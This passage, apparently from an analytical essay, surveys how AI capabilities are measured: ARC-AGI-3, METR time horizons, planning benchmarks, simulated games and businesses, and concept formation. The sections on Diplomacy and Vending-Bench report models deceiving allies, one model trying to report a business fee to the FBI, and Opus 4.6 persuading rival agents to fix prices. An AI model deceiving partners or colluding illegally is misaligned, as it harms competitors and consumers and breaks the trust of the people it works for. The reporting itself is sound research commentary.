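A harness may also only work on games its designers have seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. This harness is a small version of Block's lookup table, and it is why ARC Prize doesn't use the public games for its official scores.

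The Decoder reports that Chollet saw "a potential parity issue" in using different settings for different companies, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses. This seems the right solution, because the standard harness tests how well a model does with minimal help, while the adapter gives it the memory it would have in ordinary use.

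Entries in ARC Prize's 2026 competition had to run offline on limited hardware, so they could use much less computation. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an openly available model and a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The system doesn't train on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in those files and the model's input. Frieder credits the result to many choices in design, training and use rather than any single one.

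### What a full score leaves open

A full score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can learn the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game from little experience of it. But the score is based only on moves made in the game, so it doesn't measure the earlier training that made this possible. Astra learned these games more efficiently than a typical successful player if pre-training counts as priors, but if it counts as experience, the moves Astra saved are a negligible part of its total experience.

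The hidden games have largely different mechanics from the public ones, but a model could still score high because its developer trained it on artificial lookalikes.

A small system's training is easier to account for in full. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles without their answers. The model solved 44% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data, if one excludes language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles. That seems right, since the best language models reached 98.5% only after enormous amounts of training, and nobody knows what they would score if they had seen only those 1,000 puzzles.

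Astra's efficiency also looks different if one counts computation. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and most of that was for their time. ARC Prize estimates that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. If intelligence is efficient optimisation, as Yudkowsky holds, Astra could therefore rank well below a person even at a game it learned in half as many moves.

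ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test. Players must work out what to aim for, which is harder than solving a problem someone has stated, but the designer has already chosen the goal, and completing a level confirms it. Problem formulation in the fuller sense includes deciding what is worth aiming for without such confirmation.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that the model is artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Chollet reviewed this assessment before publication. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to measure an "invention gap", using tasks that require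 coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

A poster in the forum thread that quoted Chollet had predicted that models would do well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would say companies had gamed the test, and that he would release ARC-AGI-4. The prediction was only partly right, because ARC Prize has accepted Astra's result as real progress. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had already said that a full score would not prove general intelligence. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", so no score on any one version can show that the gap has closed.

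## Long-horizon strategic planning

The small games in ARC-AGI-3 are a limited test of strategic planning, which means choosing and revising intermediate goals over a long period, under uncertainty and often against opponents. People often confuse this with two narrower abilities. One is finding a sequence of actions that solves a fully specified problem, such as the order in which to stack some blocks. The other is carrying out a long task without losing track of it, such as rewriting a large program. A model could excel at both and still be poor at strategic planning.

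### Finding a plan in a fully described problem

Suppose blocks A and B are on a table, and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Dealing with the two parts of the goal one at a time doesn't work. If you put A on B first, you have to take A off again to get B onto C. If you put B on C first, A is stuck under both of them. The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B.

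PlanBench, a test that researchers at Arizona State University introduced in 2022, describes problems like this to language models in words and uses a program to check their plans. GPT-4 solved only about a third of the block-stacking problems, although they had just three to five blocks. There are 501 ways to arrange five blocks, so a simple search program can solve such a problem almost instantly. When the researchers disguised the problems by changing the words, so that picking up a block became "attack", for example, GPT-4 solved almost none of them, even though their structure stayed the same.

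In 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary planning problems and 52.8% of those with disguised words. It solved only about 24% of bigger problems that needed at least 20 steps. By August 2025, GPT-5 could solve about as many problems from a planning competition as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Disguising the words still lowered GPT-5's score, though by less than for earlier models.

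The disguised problems are the most informative part of this history. A search program works equally well whatever the actions are called, so a model that does worse when the words change must be relying partly on patterns it has learned about blocks. But even a perfect score would be weak evidence of strategic planning, because the test supplies the starting position, the possible actions and the goal, so the model only has to search for a sequence of actions that reaches it.

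### How METR measures long tasks

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and staff check the runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

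Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only if you remember what you have already tried. The people doing the tasks don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project well might be much faster.

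METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2025, that horizon was about an hour. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

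METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the previous set took eight hours or more, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set has a different weakness, which is that most of its human completion times are estimates rather than measurements (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

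These uncertainties affect the horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

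Some doublings of a model's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons probably made progress look faster than it was.

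### What a constant failure rate would imply

A 50% success rate is too low for most practical purposes. To estimate how long a task a model can do more reliably, the simplest assumption is that every hour of work carries the same risk of failure. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

2^(−t/h)

and the longest task that a model can complete with probability *p* is

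t = h × log₂(1/p)

On this assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon could complete tasks of about 8.7 hours with 80% reliability and 23 minutes with 99% reliability.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, so we can check the assumption. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5. The Opus figures are METR's first estimates from February 2026, before a correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
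|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

All three models are less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and the gap is widest for Opus 4.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours if the ratio between the two matched GPT-5's, and about two hours if it matched Opus 4.6's. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

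The assumption probably fails because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips with a 50% chance of ruining any attempt, six attempts at a task would all succeed 1 time in 64 and all fail 1 time in 64. Only about 3% of tasks would then give the same result every time, but about two-thirds did.

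GPT-5 therefore couldn't do some tasks at all, and a single horizon doesn't show which ones or why. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, give the example of a high jumper. You can predict her next jump much better if you know that she can clear two metres than if you know that she has cleared 85% of her attempts. They propose rating test questions on how much they demand of 18 abilities, such as working memory, and using a model's results to estimate how much of each ability it has. Such a profile could help show whether a model failed a long task because the task was too long or because it required something the model couldn't do even briefly.

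### Research tasks that people hand over

The research tasks that OpenAI's staff give to AI agents are messier than METR's. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from March to October, reaching 46%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

Agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so the rate on the longer tasks would have been about 21%. The kind of work mattered more than its length. EconoTimes gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, a difference of 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths. The figures may partly reflect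 which tasks researchers chose to hand over, since they would have little reason to give agents long tasks that looked hopeless.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in real work. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are roughly six hours for Google's models and nine hours for OpenAI's, or 41 and 33 times as long.

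Some of this gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, perhaps because it lacks access to a file. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. With a constant failure rate, that alone would make its 80% horizon almost four times shorter. This correction is substantial, but it would have to be about ten times bigger to explain the whole gap.

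Other evidence suggests that success on METR's tasks carries over only partly to ordinary work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

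### Fewer errors or better plans

A model's horizon could grow greatly without any improvement in strategy. If the failure rate is constant, a one-hour horizon means a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and a 27-hour horizon means a chance of about 2.5%. A model could get from the first to the second just by making fewer mistakes.

An AI agent could complete longer tasks by recovering from its mistakes, as well as by making fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake an hour on average. If it never recovers, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 42 minutes. If it notices and repairs 97% of its mistakes, the horizon is about 23 hours, even though it makes just as many. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better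 reasoning and tool use.

Adapting to mistakes is closer to strategic planning than avoiding them is, because an agent that finds its approach isn't working has to give up one intermediate goal and choose another. Success on METR's longer tasks is therefore reasonable evidence that models can revise their plans. It is much weaker evidence that they can decide what to aim for, because the instructions set the final goal and a program checks whether the agent has reached it. The tasks also usually don't include an opponent working against the agent.

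Data on how people use agents doesn't fill this gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents at every stage of AI research between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning by agents remained rare. The agents may have been bad at planning, or researchers may have preferred to do it themselves, in which case the low usage is poor evidence of what agents can do.

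### Games and simulated businesses

Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe, is a good test of strategy. Seven players negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero played 40 online games against people and scored more than twice the human average, which put it in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Cicero used a planning program to predict what the other players would do and choose its moves, while its language model mostly wrote messages to fit those moves. Most of the credit for the strategy therefore belongs to the planning program.

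In 2025 the media company Every had ordinary language models play Diplomacy against one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its allies. In one game, Claude Opus 4 joined a coalition after being promised a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. Models with no separate planning program could therefore form and carry out a plan that depended on misleading an opponent. Because their opponents were other models, the results don't show how they would have done against strong human players.

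Simulated businesses test planning over a longer period. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely, and it finished its worst run with less than $500. In another run, it mistakenly treated the business as failed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

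These collapses usually began when a model got something wrong, such as when a delivery would arrive, and based further decisions on the mistake. A person would probably have checked whether the goods had come. Running out of memory did not seem to explain the collapses. The models failed to keep track of a long task, and researchers can't learn much about a model's strategy until it can do that.

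Later models were much steadier. In a harder version that covers a simulated year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. Opus could therefore keep a business running for a simulated year, but it earned only about an eighth of that estimate. That gap is a rough measure of how much its strategy fell short. Models have improved a lot since February, so the gap may well be smaller now.

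Andon Labs also had several models run competing vending machines in the same place. Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which raised its profits. This is strategy in the full sense, because Opus influenced its opponents to reach a goal it had chosen along the way. It would also be illegal in most countries. But price-fixing is an old idea that economics textbooks describe, and finding a strategy that nobody has written about might be much harder.

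### Whether models can find uncommon strategies

*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper from a special issue on whether AI can do strategy, argues that language models are badly suited to finding new strategies. Under a standard definition that the paper uses, a company has a competitive advantage only if its strategy creates value and no current or potential competitor is using it, so a strategy that everyone recommends can't provide an advantage.

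The argument starts from pre-training, where a model learns common patterns sooner and more thoroughly than rare ones, so it gives common continuations a higher probability. The software that picks each token then often discards the unlikely ones. For example, it might keep only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. If the first word of an unusual idea falls in the remaining 10%, the model will never produce that word in that context. The model therefore tends to express what the paper calls the "center of gravity" of what people have written on a subject.

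*Mean Articulation Machines* concludes that models should do well at tasks such as summarising a market or applying a standard framework, and fail at strategic and scientific breakthroughs. It compares undiscovered knowledge to a ship passing far from the coast, whose wake may still reach the shore. Existing text may contain similar hints of ideas that nobody has had yet, but the hints should be fainter the further an idea is from what people have written. It's unclear how far away an idea can be before the hints no longer reveal it.

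One problem with this argument is that a rare plan can consist entirely of common steps. If a plan involves 20 decisions, with three ordinary options for each, there are about 3.5 billion possible plans, and people can't have written about more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that always chose ordinary options could still produce a plan nobody had tried. The probabilities also depend on the prompt. If someone describes an unusual company and rules out the obvious approaches, an answer that is rare in general may become the most likely one.

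Training also goes beyond predicting text. *Mean Articulation Machines* describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people like and may well favour conventional ones. But developers can also reward a model for winning, regardless of how people usually play. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned the board game Go by predicting human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it made a famous move that it estimated a person would play once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo could find this move, despite having learned from common ones, because it could work out which moves were likely to win.

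The paper's claim that scientific breakthroughs are out of reach has also failed in mathematics, where models have now proved long-open conjectures. But proofs and games of Go can be checked quickly and easily. A company may wait years to find out whether its strategy worked, and even then it can't easily tell skill from luck or try the same year again with a different plan. Reinforcement learning gets much less useful feedback in business, so a model is more likely to rely on what it learned from text. The argument is therefore more convincing for business strategy than for games or mathematics, although human strategists also have trouble learning from slow and ambiguous results.

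Even a model that was very good at finding unusual strategies might not give a company much of an advantage, because competitors can use the same model and may well get similar advice if they describe the same market. A strategy that was rare in the training text could quickly become common in practice. To stay ahead, a company would need information its rivals lacked, or would have to anticipate the advice they were getting from the model.

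## Recognising and forming concepts

Concept recognition means seeing that a situation falls under an abstract idea, and it includes forming a new idea that covers many situations. Suppose two airlines keep cutting fares. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both would earn more if neither did. Anyone who describes the situation that way has recognised a prisoner's dilemma and can use what economists know about such dilemmas. A company that asks a model for a strategy has to describe its market first, and that description may already contain most of the insight.

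Classification is a narrower skill than forming concepts. A classifier sorts inputs into categories that someone else has chosen, and it can succeed by using any feature that correlates with them. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines, describes a network that distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones very accurately. Its accuracy depended partly on rulers, which appeared more often beside malignant lesions and made the network more likely to label a lesion malignant.

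### Who chooses the description

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) used "high-level perception" to mean making sense of complex data at an abstract, conceptual level, from recognising an object to understanding a whole situation. They complained that much AI research skipped this step by starting from descriptions that programmers had written by hand.

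Herbert Simon and his colleagues built a program called BACON to rediscover scientific laws. Given each planet's distance from the sun and the time it takes to orbit, BACON searched for a combination of the two that was the same for every planet. It tried dividing one quantity by the other if they rose together, and multiplying them if one rose as the other fell.

| Planet | D (Earth = 1) | P (years) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
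|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The planets' distances from the sun (D) and their orbital periods (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

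BACON's search is short once somebody supplies the columns for D and P. Kepler had many kinds of data that he could interpret in many ways, and he spent years trying to fit the orbits around nested geometric solids. Chalmers and colleagues thought BACON's designers had benefited from hindsight when they gave it such neat data.

A defender of BACON could reply that a separate module might supply the description. Chalmers and colleagues argued that no such module could provide ready-made descriptions, because perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle. Which features of a situation matter depends on what you are trying to do with it.

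This criticism applies only partly to language models, because nobody writes their internal representations by hand. But the text they learn from already describes the world in terms of planets, distances and years, and researchers still decide how to present a test to them.

### What does xyz become?

Hofstadter invented a type of puzzle that reduces the problem to a few letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer ijl. Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* lists other answers that fit. One could replace the last letter with d, which gives ijd, or replace every c with d, which leaves ijk unchanged.

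Now suppose the string is xyz. Hofstadter's group at Indiana University Bloomington adds the condition that the alphabet does not wrap around, so nothing comes after z and the usual rule fails. The other two rules still work and give xyd and xyz. A less obvious answer is wyz. The string abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so a corresponds to z, and c corresponds to x. The direction of the change is also reversed, so moving the rightmost letter one step forward becomes moving the leftmost letter one step back.

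A program could easily generate this answer, since there are only 17,576 (26³) strings of three letters. It would have no verifier to pick it out, though. The answer wyz seems better than xyd because it preserves more of the structure of the original change, but you can only see this after describing abc by its place in the alphabet. (A present-day model that answers wyz may simply have read it, since the example appeared in print decades ago.)

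### Altered alphabets

In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved ordinary letter-string puzzles as accurately as people. To test whether it was repeating its training text, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the order of the alphabet and used larger steps between letters. For example, if the alphabet begins q, f, m, b, w and qfm changes to qfb, then fmb should change to fmw. The relation is the same as in the original puzzle, but the answer is unlikely to be in any book. They concluded that the results might not support the earlier claim about GPT-3.

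In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger comparison with shuffled alphabets and alphabets of symbols. For the simplest kind of puzzle, they collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 from each GPT model, and checked separately that the models could follow the new alphabet. The altered alphabets lowered the models' accuracy but not people's.

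Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered puzzles also required counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which GPT-4 did badly. When they let GPT-4 run code to count, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. This is a strong reply for that version of the puzzle, because GPT-4 still had to work out which letters the code should count. However, people did not need this help, so Lewis and Mitchell's point about robustness still holds. The models in this dispute are now long out of date, but in later experiments it has also been hard to tell a missing concept from a failure to apply it.

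### Asking models for their rule

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev and colleagues (2023) made puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1 that each depend on one of 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The puzzles test each idea in many settings. Mitchell (2023) reports in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4 did much worse than people.

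Two years later, OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right when it received them as text, compared with 73% for people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked the models to state the rule they had used. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second-smallest of the least common numbers, which happened to be correct.

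For both o3 and Gemini, about 27% of correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea or did not fit the examples, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The gap between models and people is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and if all of those had the same faults, the figure for people would be 26%. People also saw coloured pictures, whereas the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given the digits would start sorting them.

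When the models received pictures, accuracy understated how often they recognised the intended rule, whereas it had overstated this with text. With tools for running code, o3 produced 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini produced 6% of the grids correctly and stated the rule for 24%. The models often recognised the rule but failed to apply it, sometimes because they misjudged the size of the grid.

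A stated rule may also misreport how a model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, which makes the rules reasonable evidence but does not prove that the model used them. They also ran 48 of the puzzles three times, and a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

### Using one rule in several ways

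Someone who has grasped a rule can usually do more with it than produce the next answer. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) therefore tested whether models could use the rules behind ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in five other ways. Models had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the original puzzles. These three and two other models each passed all five additional tests on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles.

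Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests 1–8% of the time, which would correspond to passing each test roughly 40–60% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell also found that models often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly, which is harder to attribute to chance.

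On the other hand, most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and each test took place in a new conversation, so a model had to work out the rule again every time. The tests did not formally compare the models with people. The models were also older than GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency in another way. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and gave them to models with freely downloadable parameters. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore probably inferred some of the rules fully and others only in part. It did best on finding the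 centre of something (83%) and worst on counting (33%) and on judging whether things were the same or different (36%).

### A network that predicts orbits

These puzzles test whether a model can find an idea that a person has hidden in a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would form an important scientific concept just by learning to predict. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of planetary positions, simulated with Newton's laws. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen.

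Kepler could predict orbits too. Newton's theory also explained them and applied to many other things. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that Newton's contribution was ideas that could generalise to new tasks. The researchers therefore trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that already represents masses and distances. Newton's law is

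F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, and it found five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not even depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

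They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments in each of five solar systems, along with the size of the force at ten of those moments, but nobody told it that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor. All three models had surely read Newton's law. Within one solar system the masses stay the same, so multiplying each known force by the square of the distance would have given a constant. They may have made mistakes in the arithmetic, but it looks as if they mostly failed to recognise a familiar law in unlabelled numbers. These were leading models in mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those of December 2026. (The study dates from July 2025, although Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, places it a year later.)

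How the researchers had encoded the positions mattered a lot. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network never formed an accurate map of space, so it had little chance of working out distances. They gave a similar network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise in training to keep small errors from building up.

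The new network learned different things depending on how many earlier positions it received. With 100, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, as Kepler might have described it. With only two, it encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly instead. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and the force determines how that motion changes.

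Liu and colleagues showed that this kind of network can represent force, but they gave it two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two. Chalmers and colleagues' complaint about BACON could apply here too, though Liu and colleagues supplied much less of the answer than BACON's designers did. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better than the one that saw two, so training for accurate prediction alone would have favoured the ellipses.

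### Looking inside

Researchers can sometimes find a concept by examining a network's internal activity rather than its outputs. In one of the clearest cases, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small network added numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network used a version of this method for a clock with 113 hours. It saw fewer than a third of the 12,769 possible sums in training but learned to do the rest, so it had replaced memorised answers with a general rule. This is a compact concept in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, although the task was tiny.

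In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the phrase "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features, including ones for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with ones for synonyms, the model gave a synonym instead, which showed that it was using those features. Krakauer and colleagues cite the same research to show how complicated a model's mechanisms are, but a complicated mechanism can still reuse a concept.

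Mondorf and colleagues looked for shared concepts in Qwen3.5-27B's activity while it read their puzzles. They measured how often two puzzles with something in common produced more similar activity than two without it. Chance would give 50%. In the middle layers, the figure reached 73% for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, and was still almost 72% when the puzzles compared looked alike. For puzzles based on the same ConceptARC idea, such as "inside and outside", it was about 65%. The model seems to represent operations more clearly than spatial ideas. The researchers did not test whether altering this activity changed the model's answers, so they could not tell whether the model relied on it.

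Networks may form concepts that suit what they were trained to do rather than the ones researchers hope to find. Vafa and colleagues saw this in networks that, like OthelloGPT, learned to predict Othello moves. When they further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, the network often got some of the pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for a system that only has to choose a legal move. Similarly, an ellipse is a useful concept for a network that only has to predict a planet's next position. These are real abstractions, but they may help little with a different task.

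### Jagged intelligence

In a 2026 essay, Mitchell uses "jagged intelligence" to describe AI that is excellent at some problems and fails unexpectedly at similar ones. For example, one maths problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are rather small. Their size is irrelevant and the answer is 190, but a model might subtract five. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this. Like Rodney Brooks, Mitchell argues that an AI system's success at one task is a poor guide to its other abilities, even at similar tasks. She adds that any models of the world these systems have are unlike ours.

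She attributes much of this to how language models learn. People, unlike language models, seek out information, act on the world and care about the results. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and, like Firestone, recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

The best reply is that many of the failures had narrow causes. GPT-4 could solve the altered letter puzzles once it had help with counting, o3 could state rules for pictures it could not reproduce, and a network could represent force once researchers changed its input. On this view, a model may have a concept but lack something it needs to use it, which developers can often supply. Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games support this reply. In May 2026 models failed to combine simple observations, but by September they learned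 nearly every game.

The reply is convincing against the claim that language models cannot recognise abstract ideas at all. It is less convincing against Mitchell's complaint about reliability, because someone who depends on a model needs to know where it will fail, and the narrow cause of a failure is often clear only afterwards. It also does not explain why a model would state a rule correctly and then contradict it.

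Nearly all of this evidence is about recognising concepts that people already had. The researchers knew about "inside and outside", force and opposites before they looked for them, and such a test could easily miss a useful idea that nobody had thought of. There is some evidence of new ideas in mathematics. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, Vafa's co-author, credits an AI disproof from May 2026 with introducing small abstractions of its own.

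## Formulating problems

Problem formulation means deciding what question to ask, and in what terms, before searching for an answer. A new abstraction can change which questions people think of asking. In *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote that the formulation of a problem "is often more essential than its solution". They thought a solution might take only mathematical or experimental skill, whereas raising a new question takes imagination.

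Formulating a problem can mean choosing among known questions, restating a question to make it solvable, noticing that something needs explaining, or replacing the terms people use to ask questions. A system could be good at one of these and very bad at another. The physics that led to Einstein's theories of relativity includes an example of each.

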